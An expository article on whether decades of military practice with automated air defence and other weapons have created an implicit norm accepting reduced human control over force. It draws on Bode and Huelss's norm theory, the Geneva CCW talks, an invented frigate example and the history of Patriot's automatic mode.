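# Military practice and the acceptance of reduced human control over force

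## What is a norm of human control over force?

Human control over force is the ability of people to understand an attack, decide on it and stop it. Since the 1960s armed forces have passed parts of that work to machines, starting with air defence systems that track and fire on incoming missiles. The 1980s brought loitering munitions, which are expendable uncrewed aircraft that circle an area, find a target and explode on it. More recently armed forces have adopted decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Almost every government that takes part in international talks on such weapons now agrees that humans should stay in control, but they disagree on how much control that requires.

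They hold those talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Autonomous weapons have been on their agenda since 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegates, does most of the work. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years and, as Anews reported, left open whether the result will be legally binding.

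Some scholars of international relations think that armed forces have meanwhile been settling for themselves how much human control over force is enough. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that decades of designing and using such systems have already shaped an implicit understanding of what counts as enough. Whether she is right depends partly on the evidence about particular weapons and partly on what counts as a norm.

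### Norms, laws, habits and custom

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. Bode and Huelss (2022) add in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that "appropriate" covers both what people consider ethically right and what they consider fitting in practice. For example, a gunner may think a procedure is appropriate because it is humane, or because it works and every crew learns it.

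Norms and laws overlap but are not the same. A law binds because it has a recognised legal source, such as a treaty. Some norms have such a source too, and others have none. The protection of civilians, for example, is both a moral standard and a treaty rule. Bode distinguishes legal norms, in which she includes voluntary declarations as well as binding treaties, from social norms, which are often implicit and rarely written down or discussed in public. Armed drones show how norms can change while treaties stay the same. No treaty prohibits drones as a class of weapon, and the lawfulness of using them in war depends on the ordinary rules of international humanitarian law. Yet Bode and Huelss argue that access to drones seems to have made targeted killing look acceptable to some states, a marked departure from earlier understandings.

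A norm is also more than a regularity. Navies paint most of their warships grey because it is a sensible colour at sea, but they don't owe it to one another to do so, and a navy that chose orange would not be wronging the others. Where a norm exists, people treat departures from it as open to criticism, and those who depart from it tend to offer an excuse or hide what they did. This difference is hard to detect in military affairs, because outsiders seldom see the practice and may stay silent only because they know nothing about it.

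A norm of human control is most likely to be confused with customary international law, which also grows out of what states do and can bind them without a treaty. A legal custom requires a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires or allows the practice, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments almost always roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this creates no legal custom because they do it out of courtesy. States can also withhold the belief on purpose, accepting a text while denying that custom binds them to its contents. In September 2026, as the expert group neared agreement on a text about autonomous weapons, Turkey's delegation said it was ready to join the consensus. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it also placed on record that its acceptance of the clauses containing the word "must" did not acknowledge them as settled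 customary law.

Bode and Huelss argue that people can come to regard a way of using force as proper whether or not anybody thinks it a legal duty. They do not claim that the practices they study have become customary law, and write that these remain far from "a general practice accepted as law", the standard definition of custom. A norm in their sense need not be law, but it requires more than habit, so evidence that many armed forces do the same thing will not establish it alone.

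The argument draws on constructivism, the approach to international relations that explains state behaviour partly by shared ideas about what is appropriate. Rival approaches put more weight on power and material interest, so that a state keeps a weapon if it helps the state to win and gives it up if the disadvantages are too great. Constructivists accept that power and material interest matter, but hold that ideas shared with others also shape what governments want and what kind of state they think they are. A constructivist would therefore ask how a weapon came to look unacceptable, as well as what it could do on a battlefield. Bode and Huelss recall that states stigmatised chemical and nuclear weapons comprehensively only after belligerents had used them in the world wars, but banned blinding lasers before these became fully operational. Constructivists disagree over whether ideas about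 what is appropriate start with campaigners who persuade governments or in the daily work of armed forces.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all define it in roughly this way. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, reserving "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the choice of definition matters. No existing weapon meets the British definition, but Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS air defences, the Harpy loitering munition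 and arguably even the landmine meet the American one.

The Geneva experts took the functional approach in September 2026. Their working characterisation covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this very broad. On a literal reading, a sensor or an analytical program in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could supply one with data.

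Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the system can carry it out. A person on the loop supervises the system and can veto an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. A person out of the loop has no part in the decision after the system is activated.

In a hypothetical case, an operator's air defence console shows an incoming object that the software has classified as a missile. The battery will fire in four seconds unless she presses a button. Formally she is on the loop. But in four seconds she cannot compare the track with airline schedules, ask a neighbouring unit what it sees or work out why the software classified the object as a missile, so her only evidence is the classification she is supposed to check. Bode reports that people who run air defence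 systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide, whether they are in the loop or on it. An operator who must approve an attack in that time is no better informed than one who can only veto it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept on-the-loop supervision for defences against shells and missiles. They worry that in ever faster offensive weapons, such supervision would become perfunctory and leave only an illusion of control. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, adds to the problem, and they note that it is stronger when a person can only override decisions the machine has already made.

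Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, proposed a finer scale of human supervisory control. In the slightly modified version that Amoroso and Tamburrini use, with the nearest position on the loop scale alongside, it has these five levels:

| Level | Who does what | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts any attack | In the loop |
| 2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack | In the loop |
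| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack | In the loop |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks; a person supervises and can override or abort | On the loop |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement | Out of the loop |

The levels improve on "in the loop" mostly at the upper end, because that term covers someone who finds a target herself, someone who picks from a list and someone who says yes or no to a single proposal. A person who only answers yes or no has the least reason to look for anything the program missed. Still, the levels describe who performs which step, and leave out how long the person has, what she can see and whether refusing would have consequences for her. An officer at level 3 with ten seconds and only a coordinate may well have less control than a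 supervisor at level 4 with ten minutes and live video. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by asking designers to give operators intelligible information about what the machine is doing and why, and armed forces to train people in the machine's limits.

### What "meaningful" leaves open

A person's formal position does little to establish human control, so participants in this debate add the qualifier "meaningful". From 2013 the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, published a series of papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The US Department of Defense had already expressed the general idea in a 2012 directive, in which it asked for weapons that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

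States that had shown little interest in a ban liked the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this to its simplicity and its "constructive ambiguity". The phrase also allowed diplomats to discuss what people must do instead of arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. It is ambiguous because "meaningful" implies that some control is only nominal without identifying which, so campaigners can read it as a ban on most autonomous weapons, while defence ministries can read it as a description of what their crews already do.

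Interpretations of meaningful human control differ widely. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Dutch government held that commanders exercise such control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. This position is close to level 5 on Sharkey's scale. Other proposals would permit no autonomy at all and so risk outlawing Iron Dome, whose use against incoming fire has met no serious legal or ethical challenge over its autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require levels 1 and 2 by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

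Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported a Geneva draft that would have treated a weapon as autonomous if it needed only nominal human input after activation. The organisation wanted to avoid bad-faith interpretations. The draft wording helps with the case of an operator who presses a button because a manual tells her to, but it does not define the point at which her input stops being nominal.

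The experts met much the same difficulty when they tried "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in place of "meaningful". In 2025 their chair asked whether people could in some situations exercise this control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The text that the group adopted in September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported. But governments interpreted this requirement quite differently. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's delegate insisting that humans must always remain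 in control of autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate also called human control important, and added that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Turkey had already declared that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

A government gives up very little by endorsing human control on these terms. It avoids having to defend machines that kill on their own, and it can go on believing that its existing weapons comply. Delegates also reached agreement partly by cutting parts of the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had described the draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability as essential to making human control meaningful, but Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer referred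 to predictability or reliability.

Bode calls the explicit commitment to human control a soft legal norm, one that is generally accepted but whose substance remains unclear. She looks for that substance in how armed forces have designed and used weapons over several decades. Campaigners and, according to Human Rights Watch, a majority of the treaty's parties want governments to negotiate binding rules instead. Meanwhile, an operator with four seconds at a console is already working to some standard of sufficient control, which raises the question of who or what set that standard.

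## How can military practice create a norm that nobody proposed?

According to the practice-based account, nobody set the norm for how long operators should have to control a weapon. Engineers automated most of the steps that lead to a shot, and instructors taught operators to work in the few seconds that remained. After many crews had worked this way for years, a few seconds came to seem reasonable.

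In most constructivist models of the late 1990s, committed individuals or campaign networks persuade a critical mass of governments to adopt a new standard, and other governments follow. Scholars writing from the mid-2000s added that governments keep disputing what a norm means after they have accepted it. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) criticize both groups for looking for new norms almost exclusively in public debate and for concentrating on fundamental norms, which are general standards of right conduct such as human rights.

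The objection about public debate concerns timing, because Bode and Huelss want to know how certain ways of using chemical and nuclear weapons had come to seem appropriate before anyone contested them at a conference. They also reject the common assumption that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it regulates. In their later book, they argue that standards of appropriate action come to exist only through patterned ways of doing things. These practices are designing, testing, training for and operating weapons, and most people who do this work probably don't think of it as making norms.

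### Procedures and the principles they serve

Bode and Huelss contrast fundamental norms with procedural norms, which are standards of what works and is proper inside an organisation. A crew can satisfy either kind of norm while violating the other. If a crew has fired at an aircraft, an officer who asks whether it was right to shoot at something that might have been an airliner is applying a fundamental norm, while one who asks whether the crew completed its checks in the right order and in time is applying a procedural norm.

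To place procedural norms among other kinds, they use a typology by the political scientist Antje Wiener, who distinguishes norms by how general and detailed they are and how much people dispute them on ethical grounds. The warship examples in the last column are illustrations that do not come from Wiener.

| Type of norm | Generality and detail | Ethical dispute | Example aboard a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
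| Fundamental norm | Very general, little detail | Most | The crew must spare civilians |
| Organising principle | In between | Some | A named officer answers for every decision to fire |
| Standardised procedure | Narrow, very detailed | Least | The crew treats a contact as hostile if it flies fast and low and sends no friendly code |

In Bode and Huelss's reading of this typology, organising principles and procedures merely carry out fundamental norms. For example, a navy first accepts that it must spare civilians and then writes a checklist for doing so. Bode and Huelss propose to study the reverse sequence, in which the checklist determines what sparing civilians amounts to. This is plausible because the principle leaves open how a crew should recognise an airliner, how sure they must be and how long they may take to find out, so whoever writes the checklist has to decide.

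International law often leaves the same kind of gap. Its rules on proportionality, for example, do not specify how many seconds an operator needs to judge an attack. In their book, Bode and Huelss therefore distinguish a legal order, made up of rules, from a normative order, made up of regular practices and the ideas about what is appropriate that people accept along with them.

A procedure can affect a fundamental norm in two ways. It can fill in the norm's meaning, so that everybody still agrees that humans must control the use of force but crews understand this to mean that someone sits beside a veto button. Or it can displace the norm, as it would if an armed force openly treated human approval as a defect because it takes time. Filling in is harder to notice, since the wording of the principle stays the same, nobody has to argue against it, and few people outside a navy read its checklists.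 Bode and Huelss also suspect that procedures may be powerful because they attract so little ethical dispute.

They use "procedural norm" for two different things. They equate these norms with Wiener's standardised procedures, which are narrow and detailed, but their own examples include efficiency, obedience, survival and deterrence, which are about as general as human rights. In some passages a procedural norm is a broad military value that favours automation, and in others it is a specific routine that results from automation. The process they describe requires both. For example, a navy that values speed automates its guns, and its crews then learn that a ten-second check is the proper way to supervise them.

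### An invented ship and its crew

The process can be reconstructed as a sequence of steps from the 2018 article and later work. Armed forces perceive a military need and adopt a design that moves tasks to the machine. They then write training and doctrine that make the remaining human role routine. As people grow familiar with that role, it comes to seem normal and then acceptable. Other armed forces adopt the arrangement, and eventually less human involvement is enough to count as control. The frigate, crew and navy in the following example are invented.

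The frigate's crew has always followed the same routine for an unknown aircraft. A radar operator reports it, an identification officer tries to reach it by radio and compares its course with civil flight plans, and the captain decides whether to fire. This takes about a minute. Then a rival navy buys a missile that flies so fast and low that it comes over the horizon thirty seconds before it hits, and the frigate's admirals conclude that their crews are too slow. They are acting on the threat they expect, though this frigate mostly escorts merchant ships and may never meet the missile. Bode and Huelss likewise write of *perceived* operational advantages, such as processing more data than a person can, relying less on radio links that an enemy can jam, and saving on personnel.

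Engineers automate detection, classification and aiming, but keep a human supervisor who has ten seconds to veto a shot before the gun fires. Ten seconds is what remains of the thirty seconds available after they subtract the time needed to track the object and shoot it down. None of them has worked out how long a person needs to judge whether the object is a missile.

Instructors then write drills for the new post. If a supervisor vetoes firing at a real missile, the simulated ship sinks and her colleagues talk about it for weeks. Airliners seldom appear in the drills, because the course is short and the navy bought the system to stop missiles. Supervisors find that the system's classification is nearly always right, so they stop looking for reasons to doubt it, although nobody orders them to. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, notes that armed forces sometimes write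 such procedures into manuals, but more often people establish them where guidelines are missing or by departing from existing ones.

Ten years on, nobody aboard remembers the old procedure. One night the gun fires at a friendly helicopter and narrowly misses. A board of inquiry asks whether the supervisor followed her training, finds that she did and clears her. It recommends a software update but never asks whether ten seconds was enough. The routine is now a standard by which people judge one another, and a supervisor who switched the gun to manual to spend forty seconds on her own checks would have to explain herself. Bode and Huelss describe this change with terms from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. A "logic of consequences", in which people choose what brings the best result, could develop into a "logic of appropriateness", in which they do what is fitting for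 someone in their position.

Allied navies notice the system during joint exercises, where their one-minute checks make their ships the slowest in the formation. One ally buys it because it faces the same missile, and another that doesn't face the missile buys it because its allies have it and it does not want to look outdated. Bode and Huelss expect this kind of pressure, and quote Britain's Ministry of Defence worrying in 2011 that "our conceptual thinking lags behind the art of the currently possible".

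Some years later the navy plans an uncrewed boat that will attack other vessels, again with a ten-second veto. A legal adviser asks whether this leaves enough human control, and the naval staff answer that frigates have operated the same way for two decades. They are applying a time limit that made sense against incoming missiles to attacks that could wait an hour. When the country's delegate in Geneva says that her government has always kept its weapons under human control, she is sincere, because her idea of human control includes a ten-second veto.

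Nobody in this story set out to change what counts as human control. The engineers wanted to stop missiles, and the instructors wanted their students to come home alive. Bode says the same of real armed forces, writing that the current shape of the norm "is not intentional" and results from what various states have done incrementally over decades. People intended each separate decision, so her claim can only be about their combined effect. She does not treat that outcome as inevitable. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) reports an interview for the European Research Council, which funds her project, in which she stresses that policymakers and designers make choices with deep normative consequences. In the invented story, the engineers could have asked for a radar with a longer range, and the instructors could have put more airliners into the drills.

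This account also leaves out the most important step, which is why crews who are used to a ten-second veto would come to think it acceptable. People can be used to something and still think it wrong. Bode and Huelss do not settle this in their 2018 article. They write that they "assume" practices can construct standards of appropriateness, which turn into procedural norms once they become widespread. Huelss has done the most to explain how that could happen.

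### From normal to normative

Huelss distinguishes normality, which is what people do on average, from normativity, which is what they should do. On a motorway with a limit of 110 kilometres an hour, most drivers may do 120. At first that speed is only normal. But once drivers flash their lights at those who keep to 110, and learners pick up 120 as the proper speed, the average has gained some normative force, even though no legislature has changed the limit.

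Huelss argues that practice can shape norms as well as follow them, when a routine that people adopted for practical reasons becomes widespread and then affects what they regard as right or lawful. Scholars usually assume that the norm comes first, and that governments debate a standard, adopt it and expect conduct to follow, as they did when they banned particular weapons. Huelss thinks procedural norms have an advantage over legal and ethical ones, which he calls "vague, abstract and distant", because they are people's main guide when they must act. This fits the frigate's supervisor fairly well, since she has ten seconds and a checklist and cannot work out from the principle of proportionality which button to press.

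Huelss's *Norms are what machines make of them* takes the theory behind the reversal from lectures the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave in 1977 and 1978. Foucault described two mechanisms of governing, which he called discipline and the apparatus of security. In discipline, the authorities start with a model of correct behaviour and train people to match it, as an army does when it drills recruits until they all salute at the same angle. In the apparatus of security, officials first measure how people actually behave, and the distribution of that behaviour serves as the norm. An insurer that sets premiums by what the average driver does is closer to this second mechanism. If drivers change, the insurer's standard changes with them, without anyone having to repeal the old one.

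This partly answers the question about late trains. An average can become a standard once an organisation uses it to separate ordinary conduct from suspicious conduct, as the board of inquiry did when it compared the supervisor's conduct with her training. Passengers who put up with delays have no organisation that does this. But this explains at most how a routine gains authority inside an organisation that trains and inspects its members. Navies do not inspect one another in the same way, so the spread of a norm between countries needs a further explanation.

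Huelss also argues that norms are "increasingly created by machines". An operator sees the world through a display that has already filtered it, and when software learns from data what typical behaviour looks like, he thinks the learned pattern can determine who looks like a threat. This is a bolder claim than the one about the frigate, where people set the standard through what they habitually do with a machine. A reader who doubts that algorithms make norms can still accept much of the account, including that crews come to regard a short veto as proper. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bode and Huelss (2017) had urged readers to worry about the "stupid" autonomous weapons that already existed instead of waiting for sophisticated ones, and crews can form habits around either kind.

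### Where practice meets diplomacy

The frigate's country also takes part in the Geneva talks, so two sources of norms operate at once. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, examines how they affect each other. Practice-based normativity is the sense of what people ought to do that develops through designing weapons, training personnel and operating the weapons. Public-deliberative normativity comes from open debate, here in the Group of Governmental Experts. She concludes that practices with existing weapons have reduced the human role in specific decisions to use force, and that this reduced role counts as appropriate and normal.

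Bode then finds that participants in the Geneva talks ignored this standard, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it positively, but did not scrutinise it. A delegate might ignore the ten-second veto by speaking only of weapons that do not exist yet, distance herself from it by insisting that air defence is a separate matter, or acknowledge it positively by citing air defence as proof that humans remain in control.

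An earlier version of the argument went further, claiming that the talks had "discursively validated" the emerging norm, according to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*. This means roughly that delegates approved the norm through what they said and what they left out. That version mentions ignoring and acknowledging existing practice. The later article adds distancing from it, which complicates the conclusion. A government that calls air defence a special case may be protecting its air defences from regulation, but it may also be refusing to let them serve as a precedent for anything else. In the invented example, a delegate who took the second position would have given the legal adviser a good reason to reject the ten-second veto on the uncrewed boat. Distancing could therefore either protect the lower standard or keep it from spreading, and one would have to look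 at governments' later weapons to find out which.

For the norm to be international, people in many countries must also come to share it. Some practice theorists would explain this through communities of practice, groups whose members learn a way of doing things by doing it together. Gunnery instructors and test engineers from several navies could form such a community through exchange postings and joint exercises, without any negotiation between their governments. This would supply the link between countries that Foucault's mechanisms leave out. However, Lesch, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, reviews several practice theories for the study of norms and finds that work on communities of legal practice perpetuates a structural bias. Theories with this bias tend to explain what people do by what they inherit from the group, and don't account well for people who question it. Operators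 do sometimes complain that they have too little time, and a theory that treats them only as learners of the routine has trouble explaining why some routines provoke criticism and others do not.

Much of the relevant practice is also secret. In their book, Bode and Huelss call the process "silent norm-making", and Huelss and Bode (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, examine practices beyond the public space. Secrecy explains how a standard could form without public debate, but it also makes their account much harder to verify. According to Ruigrok, Bode's team cannot observe military exercises directly, least of all in Russia and China. The researchers instead attend United Nations meetings, talk informally with diplomats and officials, read manufacturers' brochures, and compare military systems with civilian ones whose documentation is easier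 to obtain.

Some of the best evidence comes from disasters. Bode told Ruigrok that major failures of air defence systems often prompted more people to speak and more reports to appear. This probably skews the record towards failures, because shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to an official inquiry, while a crew's good use of its ten seconds is rarely documented. Brochures describe what a weapon can do but contain little about how crews use it. An investigator who relied on both sources could underestimate how much control operators usually have, even if every report was accurate.

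Bode says that appropriateness need not be universal, and she gives slavery as an example of a former norm that people now regard as utterly inappropriate. So when she calls reduced control a norm, she is not approving of it or claiming that everyone shares it. She therefore does not have to show that all governments agree, but her account leaves open how many people, and which people, must share an understanding before it counts as an international norm.

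### From "may" to "has"

Over eight years the claims in this literature have grown more confident, though not steadily.

| Year | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Bode and Huelss | Autonomous weapons "may shape norms in practice" |
| 2019 | Huelss | A procedural norm of acceptable human control "has emerged" |
| 2022 | Bode and Huelss | The silent making of norms is "already underway" |
| 2023 | Bode | Practices "have shaped" what is normal and appropriate in human control |
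| 2024 | Huelss and Bode | AI technologies "may shape international norms" |
| 2025 | Bode | Patterns of use "have shaped a norm" that "appears to accept" reduced control |

Even the 2018 article was less cautious than its main thesis when it stated that standards for the use of autonomous weapons "are already emerging". Its main support for this claim was the American use of drones, which are remotely controlled. Bode and Huelss also wrote in 2018 that once one country introduces autonomous weapons, their advantages *will* shape new procedural norms and press others to follow, but in the book they changed this to *may*. By 2024 Bode took it for granted that practices make norms, as the title of *How practices make norms* (Bode, 2024) shows, and the project it presents examines how they do so.

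The claims also concern different things. Huelss based his claim that a norm "has emerged" on a friendly-fire incident in 2003, after which the crew of an American Patriot battery escaped blame because they had followed procedure. That is evidence of how one military establishment judged one crew. Bode's 2025 claim is about what states in general have come to accept, and rests on her work with colleagues on air defence, loitering munitions and decision-support systems. This research gives her better grounds for saying "have shaped" than anyone had in 2018, but it is mostly evidence about how weapons work and what their operators have to do. Showing that states regard reduced human control as appropriate would also require evidence about what people approve and criticise, and Bode's phrase "appears to accept" suggests that she is less sure of this claim.

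### What the account predicts

If the account is right, the human role in using a weapon should shrink before governments debate it, and no document should record a decision to lower the standard of human control. There should instead be a series of technical papers about reaction times and manning. This prediction is a fairly weak test of the account, because engineers change almost everything in a weapon without public debate.

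Accidents are a harder test of this account. If it is right, armed forces are likely to respond by repairing the software or retraining the crew while keeping the reduced human role. Investigators are likely to ask whether operators followed procedure, but seldom whether the procedure gave them enough time and information. The account would be weakened if armed forces regularly gave operators more of both after accidents, or if officers criticised other armed forces for giving operators too little.

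This account also has to be distinguished from the simpler explanation that crews have ten seconds because the missile arrives too fast to allow more. If time pressure were the only cause, operators would regain their larger role wherever the pressure eased, and armed forces that face no fast-moving threat would never give it up. If practice has created a standard, the short veto would persist after the time pressure ended and spread to weapons that never needed it, from defence to attack and perhaps from weapons to the software that proposes targets. People would defend it by pointing out that crews have always worked this way.

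Governments negotiating in Geneva will probably favour definitions of human control that their existing weapons already satisfy. Bode and Huelss made a more sweeping prediction in 2017, that whenever procedural norms prevail over legal and ethical ones, the latter are "likely to yield or adapt". This is close to true by definition, because procedural norms could hardly prevail unless the others gave way. It would be more useful to know how often procedural norms prevail. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues make a forecast that later events could contradict. They expect states' practices to keep shaping the norms of warfare, and the quality of human control, as long as there is no framework of global regulation.

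According to Ruigrok, Bode also worries that people who accept reduced human control in war will go on to accept it in policing, welfare and employment. This would be very hard to test, because police forces and welfare offices have their own reasons to automate and would probably do so whatever navies did.

The direction of change is uncertain because, as Bode and Huelss acknowledge, some procedural norms work against autonomous weapons. Armed forces depend on command and obedience, and one study they cite found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". The United States has cancelled several programmes after spending heavily on them. Bode and Huelss also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming nuclear missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on to his superiors. His decision is a strong argument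 for keeping a thoughtful human supervisor. They still expect autonomy to prevail, because they think current development points that way.

Practice could in principle strengthen human control as well as weaken it. If a navy gave its supervisors sixty seconds to use their veto instead of ten, a defender of the account could say that a procedural norm of command had prevailed over one of speed. The account would then be compatible with anything armed forces do. It is worth testing only in Bode's more specific current version, which holds that decades of practice have lowered the amount of human control that states accept. Air defence has the longest record, so a lower standard should be easiest to find there.

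## What did automated air defence do to the operator's role?

Until 1967, people did most of the work of shooting down aircraft. An American naval gunner in the Second World War followed his target by hand, while his gunsight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived. Radar gave earlier warning, but during the Battle of Britain headquarters staff still had to filter and plot the radar reports before fighters could intercept the attackers. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles, and other navies began to doubt that their crews could have stopped them.

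Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that human control began to weaken when supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles made air defence more complex and left crews less time. Bode dates the first air defence systems with autonomous functions to the 1960s. Close-in weapon systems came later. These are guns or short-range missiles that defend a ship or base against threats that get past its other defences. France's Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in 1980. All three can track and engage targets automatically.

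The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems. Close-in systems on warships are the most common type, and Bode and Watts cite another estimate that there are about 2,000 of them in more than 45 countries. These figures measure ownership and don't show how many crews ever let the weapon fire by itself.

### Six seconds at the console

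Air defence systems generally have a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at whatever meets criteria that people set beforehand. In simplified form, an engagement runs as follows:

| Step | What the machine does | Operator in manual mode | Operator in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Stores the zones it may fire into, based on the routes of civil and friendly aircraft | Enters the limits and selects the mode | Enters the limits and selects the mode |
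| Detection and assessment | Finds an object, calculates its course and speed, and on some systems checks for a friendly signal | Compares the result with the rules of engagement, the orders on when to fire | Watches and can intervene |
| Ranking | Puts several targets in order of priority | Can choose among them | Watches and can intervene |
| Firing | Aims and fires | Must authorise the shot | Can stop the shot |

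In automatic mode, several close-in systems, including the Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers almost two kilometres in that time. To prevent an engagement, the operator has to notice the object, doubt the machine's classification and intervene within those six seconds. She cannot call back rounds that a gun such as Phalanx has already fired.

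At the speed of air defence engagements, there may be little practical difference between approving a shot and vetoing it. But if the operator freezes, the weapon will fire in automatic mode and not in manual mode.

It is also hard to establish from public sources how much power the operator has to veto a shot. For the Crotale, Bode quotes a trade publication that describes the operator as having a time-limited option "of overriding the sensor automatically selected by the operational software". That option concerns the choice of sensor, and it doesn't establish whether or how the operator could stop a shot.

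### Twenty-eight systems on paper

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven are area defence systems, which protect a region or a group of ships with longer-range missiles, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the users, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and the number of targets it can follow or engage at once, as rough indicators of how much the machine does alone. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly responds in nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets simultaneously, which leaves an operator little time to think about each target.

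Researchers found that armed forces had mostly handed tasks to machines in small steps, often through software updates. Automation went furthest in ballistic missile defence. The developers of an Indian system said it was so automated that people might need to intervene only to abort an interception.

The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. Its sources are manufacturers' brochures, ministry press releases, trade media and think-tank reports. Manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate automation to some audiences and play it down to others. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so the catalogue may list an automatic mode that crews seldom or never use. Bode and Watts acknowledge these limits and ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

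One entry, an upgrade to the Crotale, runs against the general trend. It added an infrared camera, and the manufacturer says operators can now see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, whereas radar would only have shown that something was there. If so, the upgrade gave operators better grounds for refusing to fire without slowing the weapon.

### Too little to do, then too much

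Bode and Watts argue that automation turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, a role that is both smaller and harder. They rely largely on the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how he became less optimistic over more than 35 years with the system.

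The first difficulty for operators is poor situational awareness. Situational awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Operators acquire much of this by tracking aircraft by hand, but when they watch a machine do the tracking, they may have almost nothing to do for hours and then too much to do at once. In 2004 the general responsible for Patriot training wrote to Hawley's laboratory asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

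Complexity makes it harder for operators to know when to doubt the system. Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code and classifies objects by features such as flight profile and point of origin. Defining a hostile missile too narrowly risks letting one through, so engineers allow a range of speeds and angles, and a friendly jet may fall within it. Hawley calls such algorithms "brittle" because they handle ordinary cases well but ambiguous ones badly. An operator therefore has to know how the software classifies objects and where it tends to fail. Hawley found that automation often increases the need for expertise, although many people assume it reduces it.

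Lack of time is the third problem, and it interacts with the other two. An experienced operator who knows that her system often mistakes descending jets for missiles might use ten seconds better than someone who has only learned to follow the display would use a minute. Hawley concludes that a supposedly supervised system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

### How Patriot's automatic mode became routine

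The US Army began fielding Patriot in 1984. Engineers had adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once a person had given Safeguard permission to begin, the computer was to control most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would have tolerated very high risks. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

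Early studies, to which Hawley contributed, found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army originally told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which were too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds aimed at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those aimed at Israel. A congressional report later put the share below 9 percent, but by then the Army trusted the system.

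Hawley heard anecdotal reports that crews had nearly shot down friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode. He says he "got nowhere". The Army reduced crews' training and experience, and in 2003 it sent Patriot to Iraq with crews who had learned to trust the system.

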